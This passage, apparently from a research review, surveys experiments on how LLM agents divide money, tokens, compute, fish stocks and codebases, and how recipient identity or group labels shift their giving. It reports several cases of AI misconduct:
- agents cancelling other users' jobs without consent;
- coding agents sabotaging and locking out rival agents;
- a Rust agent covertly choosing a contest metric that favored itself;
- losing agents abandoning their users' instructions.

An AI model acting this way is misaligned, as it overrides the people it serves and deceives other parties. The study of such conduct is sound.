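An allocator that gives the best workers more work may be seeking output rather than rewarding merit. In both experiments, the allocator assigned each job before anyone had done it, and in the town even a failed job paid a commission. Choosing a strong worker therefore meant predicting that the worker would do well. Workers who had done well tended to keep doing well, so an allocator would often have chosen the same people whether it cared only about output or wanted to reward past performance.

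The human spectators in the Almås studies, by contrast, divided money after the work was over, so giving more to the better worker could not increase production. The results from the simulated town suggest at most that models allocate to increase output, and are not evidence that models share the common human view that productive people deserve more.

The equal-pay results are evidence against models rewarding contribution, at least when the prompt makes equal pay a goal. With equal pay, the most productive worker in *EconEvals* earns the same as the least productive one despite bringing in 19 times as much revenue.

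A final bonus would distinguish an allocator that favors productive workers to raise output from one that does so to reward merit. After the last job, the allocator would divide a fixed sum among the workers, when the division could no longer affect their work. An allocator that rewarded merit would still have a reason to favor the productive workers, but one concerned only with output would not.

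### Why some studies find equality and others find efficiency

Several models appear egalitarian in one study and utilitarian in another, so differences between the models tested do not explain most of the disagreement between studies.

| Model | Chose the equal division from a menu | EF1 score when told to be fair | Gini as mayor | Pay test (0 = equality, 1 = revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Over 60% in all five problems | 35% | 0.51 | 0.07 |
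| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 70% in four of five problems | 36% | Not tested | 0.16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Under 2% overall | 17% | Not tested | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.51 | 0.06 |

An equal outcome is easier to find in some tasks than in others. In the pay test, the model saw each worker's total pay after every period and could give the next large job to whoever had earned least. Splitting $100 equally in a dictator game is even easier. With 15 objects and five sets of values, the model has to search for a balanced division, and assigning the objects one at a time tends to favor total value over equality. The menu results for GPT-4o and Claude fit this explanation well.

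Failure is also more prominent in the simulated town than in the pay test, where every job gets done no matter who does it. A weak resident in the town often fails, and the mayor immediately hears about the failure and has to find someone else. That could push a model towards choosing strong residents even if it puts some weight on equality.

The prompt's wording probably matters too. The pay test made equal pay an explicit goal, as important as revenue. The mayor's prompt asked for both fairness and efficiency, and told the mayor to consider each resident's capabilities and performance. Cookson and colleagues' basic prompt left "fair" undefined. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), 11 models faced medical dilemmas in which ethical principles conflicted. All of them favored justice most often, usually treating it as equal distribution and less often as giving more to those in greater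 need. However, naming a principle is much easier than working out a division that satisfies it.

No study has yet varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A useful experiment would run the pay test with the mayor's prompt, and the town scenario with an explicit goal of equal commissions.

Models still differ somewhat within a single task. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned more towards total value than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first two columns of the table, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model to favor revenue over equal pay. Not every Gemini model leans this way, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.03 on the pay test.

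A model's average can also hide large differences between runs. On the pay test, every run of Claude Opus 4.1 scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, though the average of 0.19 looks like a mild compromise in favor of equality. A company using it could get fairly equal pay one time and nearly the highest possible revenue the next.

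## How groups of agents use a shared budget or pool

Agents divide a common pool through many small moves. Each agent looks at the current state, such as a dashboard, calendar or price, then takes or books something or places a bid. This changes what the next agent sees.

Agents sometimes try to get more of a shared resource by acting faster than the others, which gains them nothing if the others speed up too. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

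### A night on a shared token budget

The research groups that Paliskara and colleagues simulated had nearly the opposite problem, because many agents did nothing. In one scenario, four users had a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 independent tests | 72 million | Executives need the results on Monday to decide on a launch |
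| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for the final version of a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | One job in two stages | 90 million | Friday is fine |

All the jobs started automatically, and each needs 15 hours to finish. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours. By then every user has received tokens in proportion to what they wanted, but Nadia, Viktor and Omar have no finished jobs.

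A much better plan is to cancel everything except Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which together use 99 million tokens. Viktor loses little, because under the researchers' scoring his first five experiments provide about 82% of the value of all ten. But somebody has to stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs early in the night. The software let any agent cancel or shrink any job, whoever owned it.

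Many agents never took any action. The share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. In larger teams, lower scores were associated with fewer active agents, later first moves and more tokens used on jobs that never finished. These are correlations, but the example shows how inaction could lower scores.

Agents running on GPT models and Qwen3.8-max killed or shrank another user's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A utilitarian could approve of many of the takeovers for that reason, while a user who lost a job might reasonably object to having had no say. The counts depend on Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of whether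 the owner had consented, which the researchers did not check against human judgments.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The token budget is one of four environments in *Worse Together*, which has 77 scenarios and covers five models. In each environment, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator with a team of separate agents, one per user. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

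| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team that can exchange messages (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best achievable job value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Time on test machines before a software release | Share of the best achievable release value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
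| Group order or booking | One user's particular request honored | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

*CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working towards a shared goal also do much worse than a single agent with the same total workload, so differing interests among the users can't fully explain such losses.

In the release environment, four users each wanted a change merged into shared software before a deadline, but the test machines could not check every change in time. Of any two changes a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% for the coordinator.

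The clinic was fully booked, so seeing an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often avoided this. Among the urgent patients who missed their deadline, 57 to 75% got an appointment on a later day. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department. Missing information usually didn't cause Opus 5's failures. Even when the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the missed cases. The agents may have missed deadlines because they gave too much weight to whoever already had the slot.

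In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with direct messages (70%) than without them (81%), in the runs where both versions were tried. Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, and may have got most of the information they needed from those. On the token budget, where there were no such notes, teams without direct messages reached 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

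In the last environment, groups of 4 to 16 users shared a food order or a booking, and one user had a particular request. For example, a traveler might ask to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less, and an agent that restored equal shares would override that request. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

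The agent that placed the order often had not yet read about the request. Someone had sent it the request in 94 to 99% of completed runs, but it received the message before committing to the order in only 47 to 67%. The final order honored the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had received the message by then, compared with 19 to 36% when it had not.

### Who bears the loss

The losses were large, but Paliskara and colleagues measured how evenly they fell only in the ten token-budget scenarios with four users. They used the Jain index, which is 1 when everyone does equally well and 0.25 when only one of four users achieves anything:

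Jain index = (sum of the users' results)² ÷ (number of users × sum of the squared results)

The plan for Nadia and Viktor gives the four users 100%, 82%, 0 and 0 of what they wanted, for an index of about 0.5. If all four got only 10%, the index would be a perfect 1, so an even result can be much worse for the group as a whole.

Opus 5 produced more even results than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The index excludes runs in which nobody achieved anything, so it describes only the more successful runs. It also doesn't show which users lost out. The inequality might be justified if those users had the least urgent jobs, but it would be harder to defend if they had the least active agents.

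### Remedies that worked in one place and failed in another

On the token budget, adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best achievable value, and every version of the lead helped. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

That comparison is not quite fair to the coordinator, which was asked to do its best for everyone at the end of its instructions. The lead was told to spend tokens wherever they would achieve the most, and was warned against starting from equal shares. The strictest version of the lead's instructions added that giving a user nothing was a normal outcome. So the remedy set a fairness standard as well as appointing a decision-maker, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

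A lead with no guidance lowered the team's score in the hardest release scenario, from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Teams averaged 97% when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the lowest-ranked change at the start, though this figure comes from only five runs per scenario.

Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers, such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions were enough to raise the success rate to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate, though the coordinator did not have these instructions.

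For group orders, allowing only a lead to check out made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, agents honored the request in 47% of reruns with a lead and 46% with no change. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73%. The same rule raised Sonnet 5's rate from 30% to 62%.

### Bidding for a share

Prices can also divide a resource without an allocator. In the proportional bidding game, each agent i pays a bid, wᵢ, and receives an amount dᵢ of the resource:

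dᵢ = C × wᵢ ÷ (sum of all bids)

An agent whose bid is a quarter of the sum of all bids gets a quarter of C, the total amount available. Its payoff is the value of what it gets minus its bid.

Suppose agents A and B divide one unit of computing time that each values at 2. If A bids a and B bids b, A's payoff is:

2a/(a + b) − a

A's best bid is where the derivative of its payoff with respect to a is zero, which gives 2b/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same problem, so at the equilibrium both bid 0.5. Each gets half of the unit, and that half is worth 1, so after paying 0.5 each has a payoff of 0.5.

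If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half, but with a payoff of 0.9. The division is equally fair in both cases and only the price differs. However, the low bids are unstable because A could raise its bid to about 0.35, take 78% of the unit and earn 1.21, leaving B with a payoff of 0.35.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that when agents bid selfishly, their total utility at equilibrium, before subtracting bids, is at least 3/4 of the maximum. This holds if each agent gains from having more of the resource but gains no faster as its share grows. No utility is lost in the example above, because A and B value the unit equally and every division of it is worth 2 in total.

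The loss appears when agents value the resource differently. Suppose A values the whole unit at 2 and B values it at 1. The total value is highest, at 2, when A gets everything. At the equilibrium, A bids 4/9 and B bids 2/9, so A gets two-thirds of the unit and B gets one-third, for a total of 1.67, or 83% of the maximum. A doesn't bid more because a higher bid would also raise the price of the share it already has.

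The total value approaches 3/4 of the maximum when A competes with a very large number of small bidders who each value the whole unit at 1. A then gets half the unit and the others share the rest, for a total of 1.5 out of a possible 2. This is a loss by the utilitarian standard, though an egalitarian might prefer it to A taking the whole unit.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro agents play this game. The agents settled at the selfish equilibrium when told to maximize their payoff in the current round, but changed their bids very slowly when told to maximize their total payoff over many rounds.

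The agents cooperated under a third prompt, which explained that everyone would save money if all the bids fell by the same factor. In one round, after A had bid 0.1 and B had bid 0.2, A wrote that it was earning 0.566, more than the 0.50 it had earned at the start, even though its share was smaller than B's. It kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage B to match it. Over three trials of ten rounds each, the pair's payoffs approached the highest possible total.

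Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have the chance, and that reasoning about fairness is central to their cooperation. But the prompt included advice to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. The result shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have come up with one.

Cooperation broke down in larger groups when agents could see only the total of everyone's actions. An agent can calculate its own payoff from that total, so Yao and colleagues take the breakdown as another sign that the agents care about fairness. A simpler explanation is that an agent can't match or punish the others without knowing what each of them did.

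The researchers also tested agents in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. One agent held back its production for most of the game, began raising it in the second-to-last round, and chose the most profitable quantity in the last. Its earlier restraint seems to have depended on the prospect of future cooperation.

### A pool that grows back

Unlike a token budget, which only shrinks as agents spend it, a fishery can recover if enough fish remain. In GovSim, an influential simulation from 2024, LLM agents fished, talked and reflected on the results, and they knew how their catches turned into payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues withheld this payoff information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), so the agents had to learn from experience and one another.

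If R is the stock left after a harvest, the stock in the next round is:

R + rR(1 − R/K)

K is the largest stock the pool can hold, and r is the stock's growth rate. The stock grows fastest when the pool is half full. With K at 100 and r at 0.6, a stock of 50 grows by 15 units, so ten agents could take 1.5 units each in every round without depleting it. With r at 0.2, they could take only 0.5 each.

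Every agent chose how hard to fish and consumed a fixed amount per round. It could see how some of the others were doing, learn from those who did well, and punish another agent, though punishment harmed both. At the end of each round, the agents proposed rules in plain language and voted on them without debate. The winning rule applied in the next round, but the agents themselves had to decide who had broken it. A run ended if the stock collapsed or any agent starved, so agents could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

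Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, all released in 2025 or earlier, for up to 50 rounds. Each agent began with either an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant, and some groups included agents of both kinds.

When the fish grew slowly, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer if they began with altruistic norms. Groups of smaller models mostly collapsed early, whatever norms they began with. When the fish grew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than groups running on any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30 rounds, because they settled on cautious harvests and hardly changed them. Some groups of smaller models with altruistic norms fished so little that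 an agent starved.

To find out which mechanisms helped, Gupta and colleagues removed voting, information about peers' success, or both. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from successful peers lasted 17.6 rounds, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Among groups with selfish norms, those that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds on average. The researchers suggest that agents may imitate whoever is ahead in the short term, which can spread overfishing. Voting was not reliable for every model, as GPT-4o groups with voting alone lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other models in this test.

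The evidence on punishment is weaker. When Gupta and colleagues turned it off partway through a simulation, cooperation collapsed faster, but the agents followed fixed rules and did not use language models. The tests on LLM agents left punishment in place throughout, so they do not show how much it contributed.

The study also measured how long groups survived and how efficiently they fished, but not how equally they shared the catch. A run ended if even one agent starved, so a group that survived had kept every member fed. Some agents could still have become much richer than others.

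### Conflicting instructions on one codebase

Some resources can't be divided. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents running on the same Claude model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. Agents on every model sabotaged one another's work, sometimes aggressively.

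Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either never ended or ended by force, meaning that one agent locked the others out. Most runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

In some Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

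In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents invented a tournament instead. They wrote a version of the program in each language, compared their performance and let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent looked for a measure that the others would accept as neutral but would probably favor Rust. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen shopping for a metric.

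The Rust agent won, and the other two conceded. Speed may well be a sensible way to choose a programming language, so the outcome was not necessarily bad. But a contest is fair only if its rules don't favor one side from the start, and here one contestant had helped choose the rules to help itself win. The agents could have held a lottery, which would have given all three an equal chance, or asked their users to decide. Instead, they negotiated an agreement among themselves, under which the losing agents gave up their users' instructions.

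## How the recipient's identity changes what an agent gives

In most of the dictator games described so far, the allocator knew the recipient only as another player. To isolate the effect of identity, an experimenter keeps the sum and the cost of giving the same and changes only what the allocator knows about the recipient. This is difficult when the recipient is a live agent, because replacing a Claude recipient with a GPT one also changes how the recipient asks for a share. One solution is to change only the name the allocator sees.

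### A gift of $1,987

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* includes both kinds of comparison. In its test with two procurement desks, described earlier, the allocator has $12,382 for six items that cost $12,245 in total, which leaves $137. The recipient's list has eight cheaper items that cost $1,987 in total.

The agents take turns. On each turn, an agent can look up both lists before it buys an item, transfers money or sends a message. Purchases and transfers use the same payment command, so giving doesn't stand out. The instructions tell each agent to complete its own list, and warn that money it transfers to the other desk won't be available for its own items. They don't mention sharing. The recipient can ask for money but has no way to repay it.

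Giving was nearly all or nothing because of how the items were priced. Of the 59 gifts, 58 were exactly $1,987, the price of the recipient's whole list. The allocator can give away its spare $137 and keep all its own items, but the recipient's cheapest item costs $229. To give more than $137, the allocator must drop at least one item. Dropping even the cheapest, some desk chairs at $1,875, frees enough money, with the spare $137, to pay for the recipient's whole list. Giving only enough for part of the list would therefore not let the allocator keep any more of its own items, whereas in a dictator game the giver keeps every dollar it doesn't give.

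Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, who ran the study, tested five models in both roles. Of 632 sessions, 489 were valid. In the other 143, the allocator stopped while it could still afford something on its own list, so it had not clearly decided to keep the money. Kimi K3 did this in 55% of its sessions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%, which makes their rates less reliable.

The researchers also ran 500 valid sessions of a similar test in which the shared resource was computing capacity. The allocator had exactly enough capacity to run its own six batches of software tests, and could clear the recipient's whole backlog by giving up two of those batches.

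| Allocator | Gave money, all recipients | Gave money to its own model | Gave money to other models | Gave capacity to its own model | Gave capacity to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 45% | 21% | 75% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19% | 0% | 24% | 50% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 15% | 6% | 90% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 4% | 8% | 3% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 94% |

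Of the five models, Opus gave money most often and capacity least often, so neither test measures how generous a model is in general. All five gave capacity more often than money, even though this meant giving up two batches instead of one item. One likely reason is that the capacity test did not assign them a list to complete.

Agents did not generally favor their own model. In the money test, the average rate was 13.5% when both agents ran on the same model and 11.5% when they did not, a difference well within chance. Opus favored its own model in both tests, while Grok did the opposite. Grok's result is hard to interpret because Grok recipients asked for capacity less often than other recipients.

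### The name or the agent behind it

To separate the effect of the recipient's name from the effect of its behavior, the researchers ran another 320 sessions of the money test with Opus as the allocator. The recipient was either Opus or GPT-5.5, and the allocator saw it labeled as one or the other, correctly or not.

Opus gave in 55% of sessions when the recipient was labeled Opus and in 21% when it was labeled GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual model made no significant difference: Opus gave in 37% of sessions when it was Opus and in 39% when it was GPT-5.5. The recipient's needs and what Opus had to give up to help were the same under both labels, so this is good evidence that the name alone changed how often Opus gave.

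Opus's visible explanations usually didn't mention the recipient's identity. It mostly cited efficiency when it gave to a recipient labeled as Claude and its own task when it refused one labeled as another model, though both reasons applied equally well under either label. The researchers then repeated the test with Opus in both roles and collected summaries of its reasoning. Opus mentioned the recipient's model in 20 of 40 sessions, and in about 10 of those it indicated that this had affected its decision.

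### Family, size, distress and cost

Across the study's seven environments, which also measured acts such as comforting another agent, Opus showed regard for Claude models 48% of the time and for other models 36% of the time. Part of this gap is unreliable. In one environment, Opus could step in when one agent was insulting another. At first it did so 85% of the time when the victim was labeled Opus and 63% of the time when the victim was labeled as another model. In a larger rerun, the difference was only 2.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

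The evidence on size comes from a study of concern for model welfare, not of sharing. The researchers asked Opus to write code for experiments that might harm another model's welfare, such as giving it impossible tasks, and named one of 66 models as the subject. Opus voiced more concern about models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, although Opus was told only the model's name. Adding the subject's capability to its size did not improve the prediction of Opus's concern.

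Opus became much more likely to help another agent once that agent's distress passed a certain level. In this test, Opus needed the rest of its session for its own task, but could use it to reply to an agent working on a difficult proof. It replied in only 3 of 450 decisions when the other agent's message expressed moderate frustration or less. It replied 95% of the time when the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was getting frustrated, and every time when the agent also said it was exhausted and demoralized. However, the more distressed messages also described a worse problem, so Opus may have responded partly to the need for help.

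Opus also helped less often when helping left more conversations unreviewed. It stepped in to stop the insults every time when doing so left one other conversation unreviewed, 48% of the time when it left 30, and 18% of the time when it left 200. These figures come from the three conversations, out of six tested, in which the number left unreviewed made a difference. In the other three, Opus intervened at least 80% of the time at every number tested.

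Cassel and colleagues claim only "apparent" welfare regard. They define welfare regard as considering how an action could benefit or harm another for its own sake, and an agent can share for other reasons. In the money test, both desks belong to the same department, and a transfer lets them buy 13 of the 14 items instead of 6, so an agent that cared only about the department would give. An agent that gives might also be following human norms or treating a copy of itself as part of itself, and we can't tell which from its written reasons. It is also uncertain whether anything is good or bad for a model.

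### Groups that mean nothing

An agent could infer something from the name "Claude" about how the recipient will behave. Minimal-group experiments remove such information by dividing people into groups arbitrarily. As *Truth or Tribe* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in 1970 that people favor their own group even when the division is arbitrary. *Truth or Tribe* adapts the method to agents but groups them by how similar their personas are, which is a less clean test of group favoritism because similarity may be a reason for trust.

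Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, stayed closer to Tajfel's design. They ran 64 agents on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had each one choose among 13 ways of giving points to two others. In one version, option 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, option 7 gave 12 to each, and option 13 gave 7 to the first and 18 to the second. When the recipients came from different groups, the member of the agent's own group was always first, so a lower option number means more favoritism toward that group.

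| Points the out-group loses for each point the in-group gains | Average option, both recipients from own group | Average option, one from each group | Average option, one from each group, out-group human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About 0.5 | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both groups consisted of agents, the allocators clearly favored their own group. The effect was strongest in the last row, where favoritism also raised the total points. In that row, the even option took 2 points from each recipient, while option 1 gave 19 to one and took 14 from the other.

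The favoritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of restraint towards people that overrides its group bias when it believes the other side is human. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* cites a somewhat similar result from a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which most LLM agents sent less money to AI partners than to humans.

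No humans took part in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so it can't show whether the agents were more or less biased than people. Each agent's profile also described it as a student at a boarding school. In the all-agent setting, the model may have been imitating how students treat their classmates, which would be little evidence of how it treats other AI systems. Although the agents received nothing from their own choices, the prompt stated that their final outcome depended on what others gave them, which could have given them a reason to support their own group.

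### What agents have seen their group do

The allocators in these experiments gave up nothing by showing favoritism. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen tested whether favoritism persists when giving means keeping less for oneself. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divided points for ten rounds, and then each made a series of separate decisions, with or without a record of those rounds. In one version, an agent split ten points between one member of each group. In the other, it could also keep some of the points, though they couldn't be exchanged for anything.

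Chen measured favoritism as the in-group member's points minus the out-group member's. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear bias when they had to give all the points away, the group names alone produced a typical gap of about 6 points. This fell to about 2 when the models could keep points for themselves. Part of the drop occurred because agents that kept points had fewer to give. In one test, agents kept about 4 points. If they had split the other 6 in the same proportion as before, a gap of 6 would have shrunk to 3.6, but the actual gap was about 2.6, so the bias also seems to have weakened.

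In the version where agents could keep a share for themselves, the record of past rounds mattered more than the names. The record widened the gap by roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents with a record also kept less for themselves, so they had more to divide unevenly. Most models extended the favoritism to strangers who had the same group name but no record of their own.

Chen then replaced the real record with invented ones to find out what the agents were responding to. The table shows the resulting gap for six of the 18 models. A negative number means the agent gave more to the out-group member.

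| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Groups favor themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
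| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Chen concludes that agents copy the behavior they have seen in their group and have no fixed loyalty to it. The third column of results is the strongest evidence, since a loyal agent should not favor the other group just because its own group did. When the agents produced their own history, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so it saw mostly equal splits. Once it saw groups favoring themselves, it favored its own group too. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favoritism towards its own.

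The size of these effects depends on the prompt, especially for smaller models. A plain-prose version of the instructions eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under all four wordings in the nine stronger OpenAI models.

Chen had no human sample either, and compared the agents with published findings about people. Some patterns matched, such as agents identifying less with their group after its members had mistreated them, but others did not. People tend to judge a wrongdoer from their own group more harshly than one from another group, but several models gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheater from the other one. Psychologists also expect people to move to a richer group when they can do so freely, but on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents accepted at most 10% of offers to move.

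### When one recipient deserves more

Recipients differ only in name in the relabeling test with Opus, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and in Chen's decisions without a record, so none is more deserving than another.

A record of past rounds gives agents a reason to treat recipients differently. If each group favors itself, the in-group member has probably been generous to the agent, so a larger gift could be repayment rather than favoritism. The last column of the table separates the two motives. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

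Chen also varied the recipient's conduct. When a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave that member nothing or almost nothing, but barely changed what they gave to the rest of the group. Seven of eight models gave 4.8 to 6.4 points less to a tournament winner who had cheated than to one who had won fairly. Winning fairly did not always bring a larger gift, though. GPT-4.1 cut its gift to a successful member from 6.9 points to 3.9, and some models' stated reason was that a winner needed the points less.

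Need also affected how models treated strangers. With no record of either stranger, 11 of the 15 models gave the poorer one 1.1 to 2.1 points more. In all of these tests, however, the experimenter supplied the points, so no recipient could deserve them for producing them.

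## How agents agree on a rule by discussion

Agents that disagree about how to divide something can try to settle on a rule first. The agents in Gupta and colleagues' fishery voted on harvest limits without debate, and some of Anthropic's coding agents improvised a tournament. In other experiments, agents state their views and argue before they vote or submit final proposals.

Agents can end a discussion in agreement even if the discussion did not create a norm. They may have held the same view before it began, or some may have gone along with the majority without changing their views. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know each agent's position before it heard from the others, and whether it follows the rule afterwards.

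### People choosing a principle behind a veil

Rawls argued that people would choose fair principles if they did not know their own place in society, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. He expected them to choose the rule of helping the worst-off. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this prediction with students in Poland, Canada and the United States in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026).

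Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave 34 groups of five students four principles for distributing income. The table shows how these principles could lead to different choices among four invented distributions.

| Richest 5% | Next 10% | Middle 50% | Next 25% | Poorest 10% | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 | $22,300 | Highest average |
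| $34,000 | $27,000 | $23,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | $21,100 | Highest average with a floor of $12,000 |
| $28,000 | $25,000 | $22,000 | $16,000 | $13,000 | $20,200 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| $24,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,900 | Highest income for the poorest |

The floor principle is incomplete until someone sets the amount of the floor. In this example, a floor of $8,000 leads to the same distribution as maximizing the average, and a floor of $15,000 leads to the same one as Rawls's principle. Two groups could therefore both choose a guaranteed minimum and still favor quite different distributions.

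The students first ranked the principles on their own. In four practice rounds, each student picked a principle, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. They also saw what they would have earned under the other principles. Each group then discussed the principles for at least five minutes. The students knew that the stakes would be higher, but not which distributions would apply. A group's choice had to be unanimous and be confirmed by secret ballot. If a group failed to agree, a random draw determined its pay.

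Of the 34 groups, 23 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. One chose Rawls's principle, one chose the highest average with no minimum, and two chose a limit on inequality. The other seven did not agree on a rule.

### The same experiment with agents

To repeat the experiment with agents, Deck and colleagues had to spell out much that people do without instructions. They told the agents to behave like college students and gave each one a limited memory that it managed itself. The agents took turns speaking in random order, for at most ten rounds by default. Before each round, the researchers privately prompted each agent to assess the situation. The agents could not ask the experimenter questions, and their pay was only a number added to a bank balance.

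Deck and colleagues also removed the option of proposing a new principle, which the students had but never used. The agents could therefore agree only on a rule from the list.

The main comparison used 33 groups running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Other groups ran on three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni) or three American ones (gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast). In a separate test, the researchers used only the Gemini models and varied the language of the agents' instructions and personas.

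| Who took part | Number of groups | Highest average with a floor | Highest income for the poorest | Highest average | Highest average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini (main comparison) | 33 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other US models | 33 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, in English | 34 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
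| Gemini, in Mandarin | 34 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, in Spanish | 34 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

The Gemini groups favored the same principle as the human groups, and did so more often (88% of groups, compared with 68%). The samples are so small that chance could explain that gap, though only barely, and could easily explain the difference between three and seven failures to agree.

The differences among the models are harder to dismiss. Groups running on Chinese models chose Rawls's principle 14 times, while the Gemini groups never did. But the table pools three models from each country, and one of them could account for much of the result, so this doesn't show that Chinese models in general are more Rawlsian.

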